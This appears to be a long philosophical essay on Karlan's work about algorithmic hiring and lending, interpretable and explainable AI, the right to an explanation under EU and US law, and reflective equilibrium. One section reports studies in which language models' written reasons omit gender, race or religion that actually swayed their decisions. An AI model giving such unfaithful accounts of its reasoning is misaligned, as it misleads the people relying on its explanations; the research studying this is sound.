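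Where people can't abstain, they may be able to use algorithms that they understand. Explainable AI, which Karlan and Allen also value, usually relies on a second model that learns how an opaque one reaches its outputs. Interpretable AI instead uses a model simple enough for a competent person to read directly, such as a scoring sheet that awards points for each year of experience. Researchers often defend these methods as a benefit to the people affected by decisions, who may also claim a right to an explanation. Karlan argues that the case for interpretable AI may be strongest when it is based on the benefit to the decision-maker. An explanation may do little for an applicant who has already lost the job, but Hallie can act on information she gets before deciding.

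Other things being equal, Karlan prefers interpretable models, because an explainer adds uncertainty. But he says they often perform much worse than opaque ones, and that companies keep many algorithms secret, so explainable AI will sometimes be the only option. Someone who can read a model may also fail to see what is wrong with it. Hallie might approve a scoring sheet that rewards unbroken employment without realising that it puts many mothers at a disadvantage.

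In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) doubt that explainable AI can do much for users yet. They cite experiments in which explanations didn't help people reject a program's wrong answers, accept its right ones or anticipate its response to new cases. They suggest adding warnings, for example when a case is very unlike those the program learned from. Such a warning could prompt Hallie to read an unusual résumé herself, though the approach still needs testing.

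### Asking a language model for its reasons

Karlan's contrast between the filter and the assistant depends on the claim that algorithms can't answer questions about their choices. Hallie could now ask a language model to sort the résumés and explain each decision. The important question would then be whether its explanations are true.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven language models on a task much like Hallie's. Each model read a résumé and a job description, reasoned in writing and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers had 1,336 of these inputs and made paired versions that differed in one factor, for instance by changing "Neil" to "Neila". They checked whether the decision changed significantly more often in one direction than in the other. They then read the model's reasoning in the pairs where the decision had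 changed, and counted the influence as unstated if the model cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of them.

Five of the seven models had unstated preferences based on gender, and five had them based on race. The effects were about three to five percentage points, so changing the name on 100 applications would change the number of interviews by about three to five. In a similar test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of an application and approved another that differed by a single sentence about religion. It never cited religion, but it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one answer and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who read only one of the answers would have had no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

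Models' explanations still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from the idea that a true explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

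(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that the explanations reflect some self-knowledge.

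However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the next case wrong. Scores were lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can predict most of a model's decisions and still omit something that changes a few in every hundred. Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, changes of race or sex were no more likely than other changes to make explanations highly misleading. Omitting race or sex was therefore probably not the main source of error in their data. But a manager who cares about fairness needs to know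 about even a few decisions that depend on race or sex.

Both groups tested models from 2025, and the evidence is mixed on whether bigger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can name a change to the input that would reverse their own decision, and reports a gain of 12 percentage points each time model size doubles. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. Training on accurate reports may help. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave two models random preferences about things such as flats, then asked how much weight they put on each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was about 0.5, and rose to about 0.75 after the models were trained on accurate reports.

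Karlan's contrast therefore needs revising. Hallie can question a language model, but she can't accept its answers without checking them or hold it responsible when they are false. A human assistant with an unconscious prejudice might also give her false reasons. But she can show the model the same résumé under a thousand different names, which she couldn't expect a human assistant to tolerate, and she would learn more from that than from asking the model to explain itself.

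### Knowing how algorithms behave in general

Karlan's remaining remedy is what he calls second-order knowledge, which is knowledge of algorithms' inputs, outputs and effects but not their inner workings. Hallie can find out that most algorithms learn from biased data without taking a course in machine learning. Karlan thinks knowing this would often be enough to make her cautious, though he admits that she still wouldn't know whether her own filter was biased.

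This limitation is more serious than he suggests. The research Karlan cites would lead Hallie to expect a filter to favour white men. Yet in the hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues, every unstated preference based on gender favoured women, and every one based on race favoured candidates with names associated with Black people. If Hallie used one of the models tested and corrected for the bias she expected, she could make the search less fair.

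She couldn't safely assume the opposite bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a test of 18 models on anonymised résumés that still mentioned languages and hobbies. Résumés that suggested Chinese or white men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women, and asking the models for a rationale didn't reliably reduce the bias. Hallie can know from general knowledge that a filter may be unfair, but she would have to test her own to learn whom it favours. If the seller won't allow that, she can at least read a random sample of the résumés the filter rejected.

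### When the values themselves change

Buijsman and colleagues treat authenticity as one part of autonomy, alongside competence, whereas Karlan separates authenticity from autonomy. Karlan asks whether a decision matches the values a person holds when she makes it. More importantly, they object that this assumes she acquired those values authentically. Suppose that after years with the filter, Hallie comes to think graduates of elite colleges are the best candidates and stops worrying about everyone else. Her decisions would match her values again, so Karlan's definition would count them as authentic, even if the filter had changed what she valued.

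Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of values is authentic only if the person could become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. After the AI was gone, they still made more errors than people who had never used it. In another experiment, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey tended to echo its view. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't.

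These experiments don't show that AI permanently changes people's values. Vicente and Matute measured errors, not values, and gave people only one task after removing the AI. An opinion about social media is closer to a value, but that experiment doesn't show that shifts in opinion build up over years. Buijsman and colleagues offer such a buildup as a hypothesis.

Karlan anticipates part of the problem when he worries that people who depend too much on an algorithm may lose sight of their own values or adopt the algorithm's. He also argues that there is nothing good about a Hallie who never cared about fairness being true to her bad values, and he could say the same of the changed Hallie. But this reply fails when the old and new values are both decent. If years of recommended articles turned Georgia from someone who loves philosophy into someone who loves legal practice, neither life would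 be worthless, and it would still matter how she came to prefer one. Karlan would need an account of how people acquire their values to say what, if anything, had gone wrong.

To guard against such changes, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", meaning design choices that slow people down and make them reflect. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how well it works. Hallie could try a version of this without new software by writing down what she is looking for before she opens the filter's list, then comparing her notes from year to year.

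## The right to an explanation, and how to inquire into AI

The applicants whom Hallie's filter rejected might also want to know why. Many philosophers and legislators think that people in their position have a right to an explanation, meaning a moral or legal entitlement to learn why an automated system made its decision or how the system works. Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, a political theorist at the University of Warwick, disagree. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, they argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

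### Why someone might have the right

In an invented case, Rosa asks a bank to lend her €10,000 to replace her van. A neural network estimates her chance of defaulting at 12%. The bank lends only to people below 8%, so it sends her a letter refusing the loan.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks people in Rosa's position need more than this. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she bases the right on informed self-advocacy, the ability to understand and respond to decisions that affect one's prospects. Rosa can't tell from the letter whether to correct a mistake in her records, pay off a credit card or complain about discrimination. The argument applies even if the bank was right to refuse her, because she would still have to plan what to do next.

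Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust. They treat Rosa's consent to the bank's use of her data as an assurance of trust in a transaction that is still open, so the bank continues to owe her something after she signs, including an account of what it did. If her consent were a finished transaction, it would cover very little, because neither she nor the bank could foresee every use of her data. This argument fits Rosa, who handed over her data herself, better than it fits someone whom a company scores using data bought elsewhere.

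### Three versions of the right

Karlan and Kugelberg distinguish several meanings of the right to an explanation and focus on the three they find most plausible and popular. Rosa might claim an explanation of the bank's decision about her. She might claim one on grounds of public reason, the idea that citizens must have sufficient reason to accept the laws that bind them. Or she might ask for a higher-level explanation of the whole lending system. Karlan and Kugelberg conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. Rosa's case illustrates how each objection could be argued.

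Suppose a loan applicant's file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. A right to inspect and correct her data would solve the problem without anyone explaining the network, so a right to an explanation looks superfluous. Or suppose the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the distribution of a system's decisions can reveal such bias even if nobody understands the system. Buijsman (2026) recounts her argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. An explanation of one refusal might not reveal the bias.

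The charge of impossibility can apply only to some kinds of explanation. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that an algorithm's complexity doesn't automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. The bank could vary Rosa's data, rerun the network, and tell her that she would have got the loan if she had owed €1,500 less on her credit card. But it may be unable to give her an account that is both short enough to understand and complete enough to be true.

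But the easiest kind of explanation to get may not give Rosa what she needs. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines these counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision. They give people some power, because Rosa now knows how to get the loan. But she still can't tell whether the bank's rule is sensible, so she has to take the advice on authority. Pamuk's more worrying example is a child-protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents to move house or quit alcohol if they want their child back. Parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them, and the state would gain power over their private lives.

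Lawyers had made a related complaint years earlier. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that looks like a remedy but doesn't help them. They noted that individual rights in privacy law have tended to put an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. They wanted more use of impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf, but still gave rights a firm place among the remedies.

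Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that challengers need both access to the evidence and a law under which the decision counts as wrongful. Telling someone that her risk score was 0.73 doesn't let her check the score or test alternatives. This supports Karlan and Kugelberg's view that an explanation may be a poor means to redress. But explanations aren't superfluous, because if Rosa has no idea what counted against her, she won't know what evidence to ask for.

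The version based on public reason fits Rosa's case less easily, because a bank doesn't make laws. She would have to direct her claim at the laws that allow banks to lend this way. Citizens might have sufficient reason to accept those laws if lending is accurate and fair and applicants can appeal refusals, even if nobody can explain a particular score. Kugelberg himself defends a version of public reason in his doctoral thesis, according to Stanford Ethics in Society's *Henrik Kugelberg*. The philosopher Seth Lazar sets a stricter standard. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he argues that people generally must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. On Lazar's view, a government that can't explain its systems still has a duty to explain them,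 and so has a reason not to use them.

Pamuk also makes the best case for explaining whole systems, although she doesn't address Karlan and Kugelberg's paper, and thanks them only for their comments on hers. She wants officials to justify the choices behind a system in terms the public can understand, including who gains, who loses and why. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set school-leavers' A-level grades. It said it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, and people could see how those aims had led to lower grades for state-school pupils. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials published far more technical detail about a child-welfare algorithm, but researchers still disagree about whether it is biased, and the county has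 never publicly defended the value judgements behind it.

The A-level case shows that a system-level explanation can achieve something that audits and data access might not have. But the case involved a simple algorithm rather than machine learning, and it affected many people at once who were ready to protest. It is also better evidence for a duty officials owe to the public than for a right one person could enforce, so Karlan and Kugelberg could accept the duty and still deny the right.

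### Asking more of algorithms than of other policies

Karlan and Kugelberg also accuse defenders of the right of a double standard. They see no good reason to demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for decisions in similar areas of social and natural science policy. A central bank, for example, may raise interest rates partly because of an economic model that few borrowers could follow. Rosa's mortgage then costs more, but hardly anyone thinks she has a right to an explanation of the model. Buijsman describes a similar argument by Alex John London, who points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work.

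One reply is that the central bank didn't single Rosa out, whereas the lender made a decision about her in particular. Pamuk adds that automation removes the conversation in which a person could once argue her case. People who follow an algorithm's advice also make its predictions look more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

The comparison can also support the other side, because central banks publish reasons for their decisions and their officials answer questions from legislators. If algorithms should meet the same standard, the people who run them should justify their systems publicly. So the complaint is stronger against a right to have one's own case explained than against Pamuk's proposal.

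### The cases that only an explanation would catch

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure an important good, such as catching an unjustified decision about an individual. Suppose everything in Rosa's file is correct, and an audit finds that the bank treats men and women alike. But her old bank closed all its accounts when it merged with another, and the network treats a recently closed account as a sign of trouble. Neither a data check nor the audit would reveal this problem. If someone told Rosa that the closed account had counted against her, she could easily explain why it was closed.

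Karlan and Kugelberg think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Suppose 30 of a bank's 1,000 refusals are mistakes, and data checks and audits catch 27 of them. Explanations would help only the other three people, but nobody knows beforehand who they are. Rosa can't claim an explanation on the grounds that her case is exceptional, because she would need the explanation to find that out. Many familiar rights have this structure. People can appeal against convictions, for example, even though most convictions are sound.

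Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that the bank would catch more mistakes if it spent the money for 1,000 explanations on better audits. That may be true of an opaque network, but with a simple scoring sheet the explanations would cost almost nothing. How rare the exceptions are is also an empirical question, and the answer may differ for loans, hiring and welfare payments.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that explanations help self-advocacy only if they are true and people can check them. In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover what to look for, they think insisting on such explanations reduces accuracy. They conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to an explanation. This directly challenges Vredenburgh, but it seems to apply less to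 Rosa than to someone seeking a creative job, because a lender knows in advance that it wants repayment. But Cordasco and Véliz also think that legality, fairness and trust sometimes require a full explanation, so their argument doesn't rule out Kim and Routledge's.

### What the law gives Rosa

In the European Union, Rosa already has a legal right of this kind. According to Tech Policy Press, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People can also demand human intervention and contest the decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because only the regulation's preamble mentions explaining "the decision reached", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic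 AI* (2026) notes.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified what the right requires on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer refused by a mobile phone company after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, calls the right one of the most important remedies people have for contesting AI, though the title suggests doubts about how much it achieves.

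Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers many high-risk uses, including credit scoring. But an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so it is debatable whether the delay covers it. For now, it is safer for Rosa to rely on the GDPR.

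The United States has no general right to an explanation, but its credit laws require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. In 2022 and 2023 the federal consumer finance regulator said that a model's complexity didn't excuse lenders from this duty. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, but the duty remains. A Colorado law that requires explanations of consequential decisions is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) proposes a statutory right in automated lending.

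Legislators can create a right that morality didn't require, so these laws don't refute Karlan and Kugelberg. But they count against the idea that explanations and other remedies are alternatives. Under the GDPR, Rosa can ask for an explanation, inspect her data and have a person review the decision, and the explanation may help her use the other two remedies better.

### Does this fit his support for intelligible AI?

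In his paper on authenticity, Karlan argued that the strongest case for interpretable AI may be that it benefits the person making the decision. He can consistently hold both views, because a bank may have good reason to use a model that its staff understand without owing Rosa an explanation of it.

In practice, though, his earlier advice weakens his later argument. A loan officer who can read a scoring sheet can tell Rosa where she lost points, so banks that took the advice could no longer say that explanations were impossible. Karlan also expected explainable models to be less accurate, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

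The benefit to decision-makers may also be too weak to motivate them to seek explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders with help from an AI that predicted defaults. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial, which suggests that people were avoiding uncomfortable knowledge about discrimination. A lender like this won't ask for an intelligible model for the sake of her own values, but she would have to look at the explanation if Rosa had a right to one.

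Buijsman argues that even people who care only about good outcomes should want explainable decisions. In one experiment he cites, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Those whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75%, apparently because they made less effort. The experiment shows that a more accurate program can lead to worse decisions, but it doesn't show that explanations would have kept the recruiters alert. Buijsman recommends giving AI a smaller role, so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. Rosa's loan officer might assess the application herself and use the network only to flag files for a second look. The officer could then give Rosa the real reasons for the decision.

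### What the success of machine learning proves

Banks use opaque networks because such networks have been so successful, and many researchers take that success as evidence for an empiricist approach to AI. Empiricists about the mind think that its abilities come mainly from experience, while nativists think that it starts out with much specialised structure. In "AI empiricism: the only game in town?", Karlan argues that the standard way of building deep networks is a kind of empiricism, since it relies on general learning methods and large amounts of data. He accepts that the results are impressive but denies that they give strong reasons to think this approach is right. PhilPeople lists the chapter as forthcoming in a Routledge collection on AI in science.

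One reason to be cautious is that the approaches haven't received equal effort. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every project has a 5% chance of a breakthrough whichever approach it takes, and that 200 projects are empiricist and ten are nativist. The empiricists should expect about ten breakthroughs, while the nativists have about a 60% chance of getting none (0.95¹⁰). Ten empiricist breakthroughs and no nativist ones would then be weak evidence about which approach is better.

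The computer scientist Richard Sutton draws the opposite conclusion in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision spent years building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that used growing computing power eventually outperformed those programs. If Sutton is right, the unequal effort is partly a *result* of the evidence, because many researchers left the structured approaches after these had been fairly tested.

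Go provides evidence for both sides. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned without any human games and beat the older version 100–0, which supports Sutton. But its designers had built in the rules of Go and a method for searching through possible moves, and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that such features amount to innate structure. The success of machine learning is good evidence that less hand-built knowledge is often enough, but it doesn't show how little structure a system needs, or that a different mixture would have done worse.

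### Inquiring without first principles

People have to form views about such questions, and about what banks owe their customers, long before experts agree. Karlan's work in non-ideal epistemology bears on how they should do it. In "On non-ideal individual epistemology", a short comment published in the *International Journal of Philosophical Studies* in 2024, he responds to Robin McKenna's book *Non-Ideal Epistemology*. McKenna avoids escalating the dispute between people who study ideal reasoners and people who study real ones. Karlan agrees that the two groups often work on different things, but he promises "much less tact" and sketches a more combative position for the non-ideal side.

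He applied this outlook to technology ethics in his lecture on reflective equilibrium at Kansas State University on 16 October 2025. PhilPeople lists no published version. Reflective equilibrium means adjusting general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit together. Philosophers usually treat it as a way to justify beliefs they already have. Karlan takes up an idea from a 1979 paper by Norman Daniels that it can also be a method of inquiry, by which people who don't know the true moral principles can learn moral truths.

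Rosa's case shows how this might work. Someone could begin with the principle that people have a right to an explanation of every automated decision that seriously affects them, and the judgement that the bank owes Rosa one. They then consider the central bank, and don't think it owes every borrower an explanation of its model. They now have to change the principle or one of the judgements. They might limit the principle to decisions about particular people, or to cases where nothing else would catch a mistake. To apply the second limit, they would need to find out how many mistakes data checks and audits miss. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in much the same way when they complain about double standards, since they ask people to make one judgement consistent with others.

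Karlan's case study is the debate about what role general principles should play in AI ethics. Critics say that principles such as fairness and transparency are too vague to settle hard cases. On Karlan's approach, principles don't have to settle these cases at the start, because inquirers can revise a principle as they learn from cases.

A standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that it demands too much thought from ordinary people. Karlan argues that, together with reasonable norms for gathering evidence, it is one of the few ways forward for people who are moderately rational but uninformed. The objection does seem weaker when reflective equilibrium is treated as a method of inquiry. Rosa's neighbour can notice that two of her own beliefs conflict and look for a relevant fact, even though nobody can make all their beliefs fit together.

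A harder problem is that people can make their views coherent by giving up the wrong one. John might conclude that his habit of hiring men is sound and that his principle of equality needs an exception. Under norms for gathering evidence, he should check how the women he rejected did in other jobs. But Karlan's work on implicit attitudes suggests that people can have motives to explain such evidence away, so John may need others to check his reasoning.
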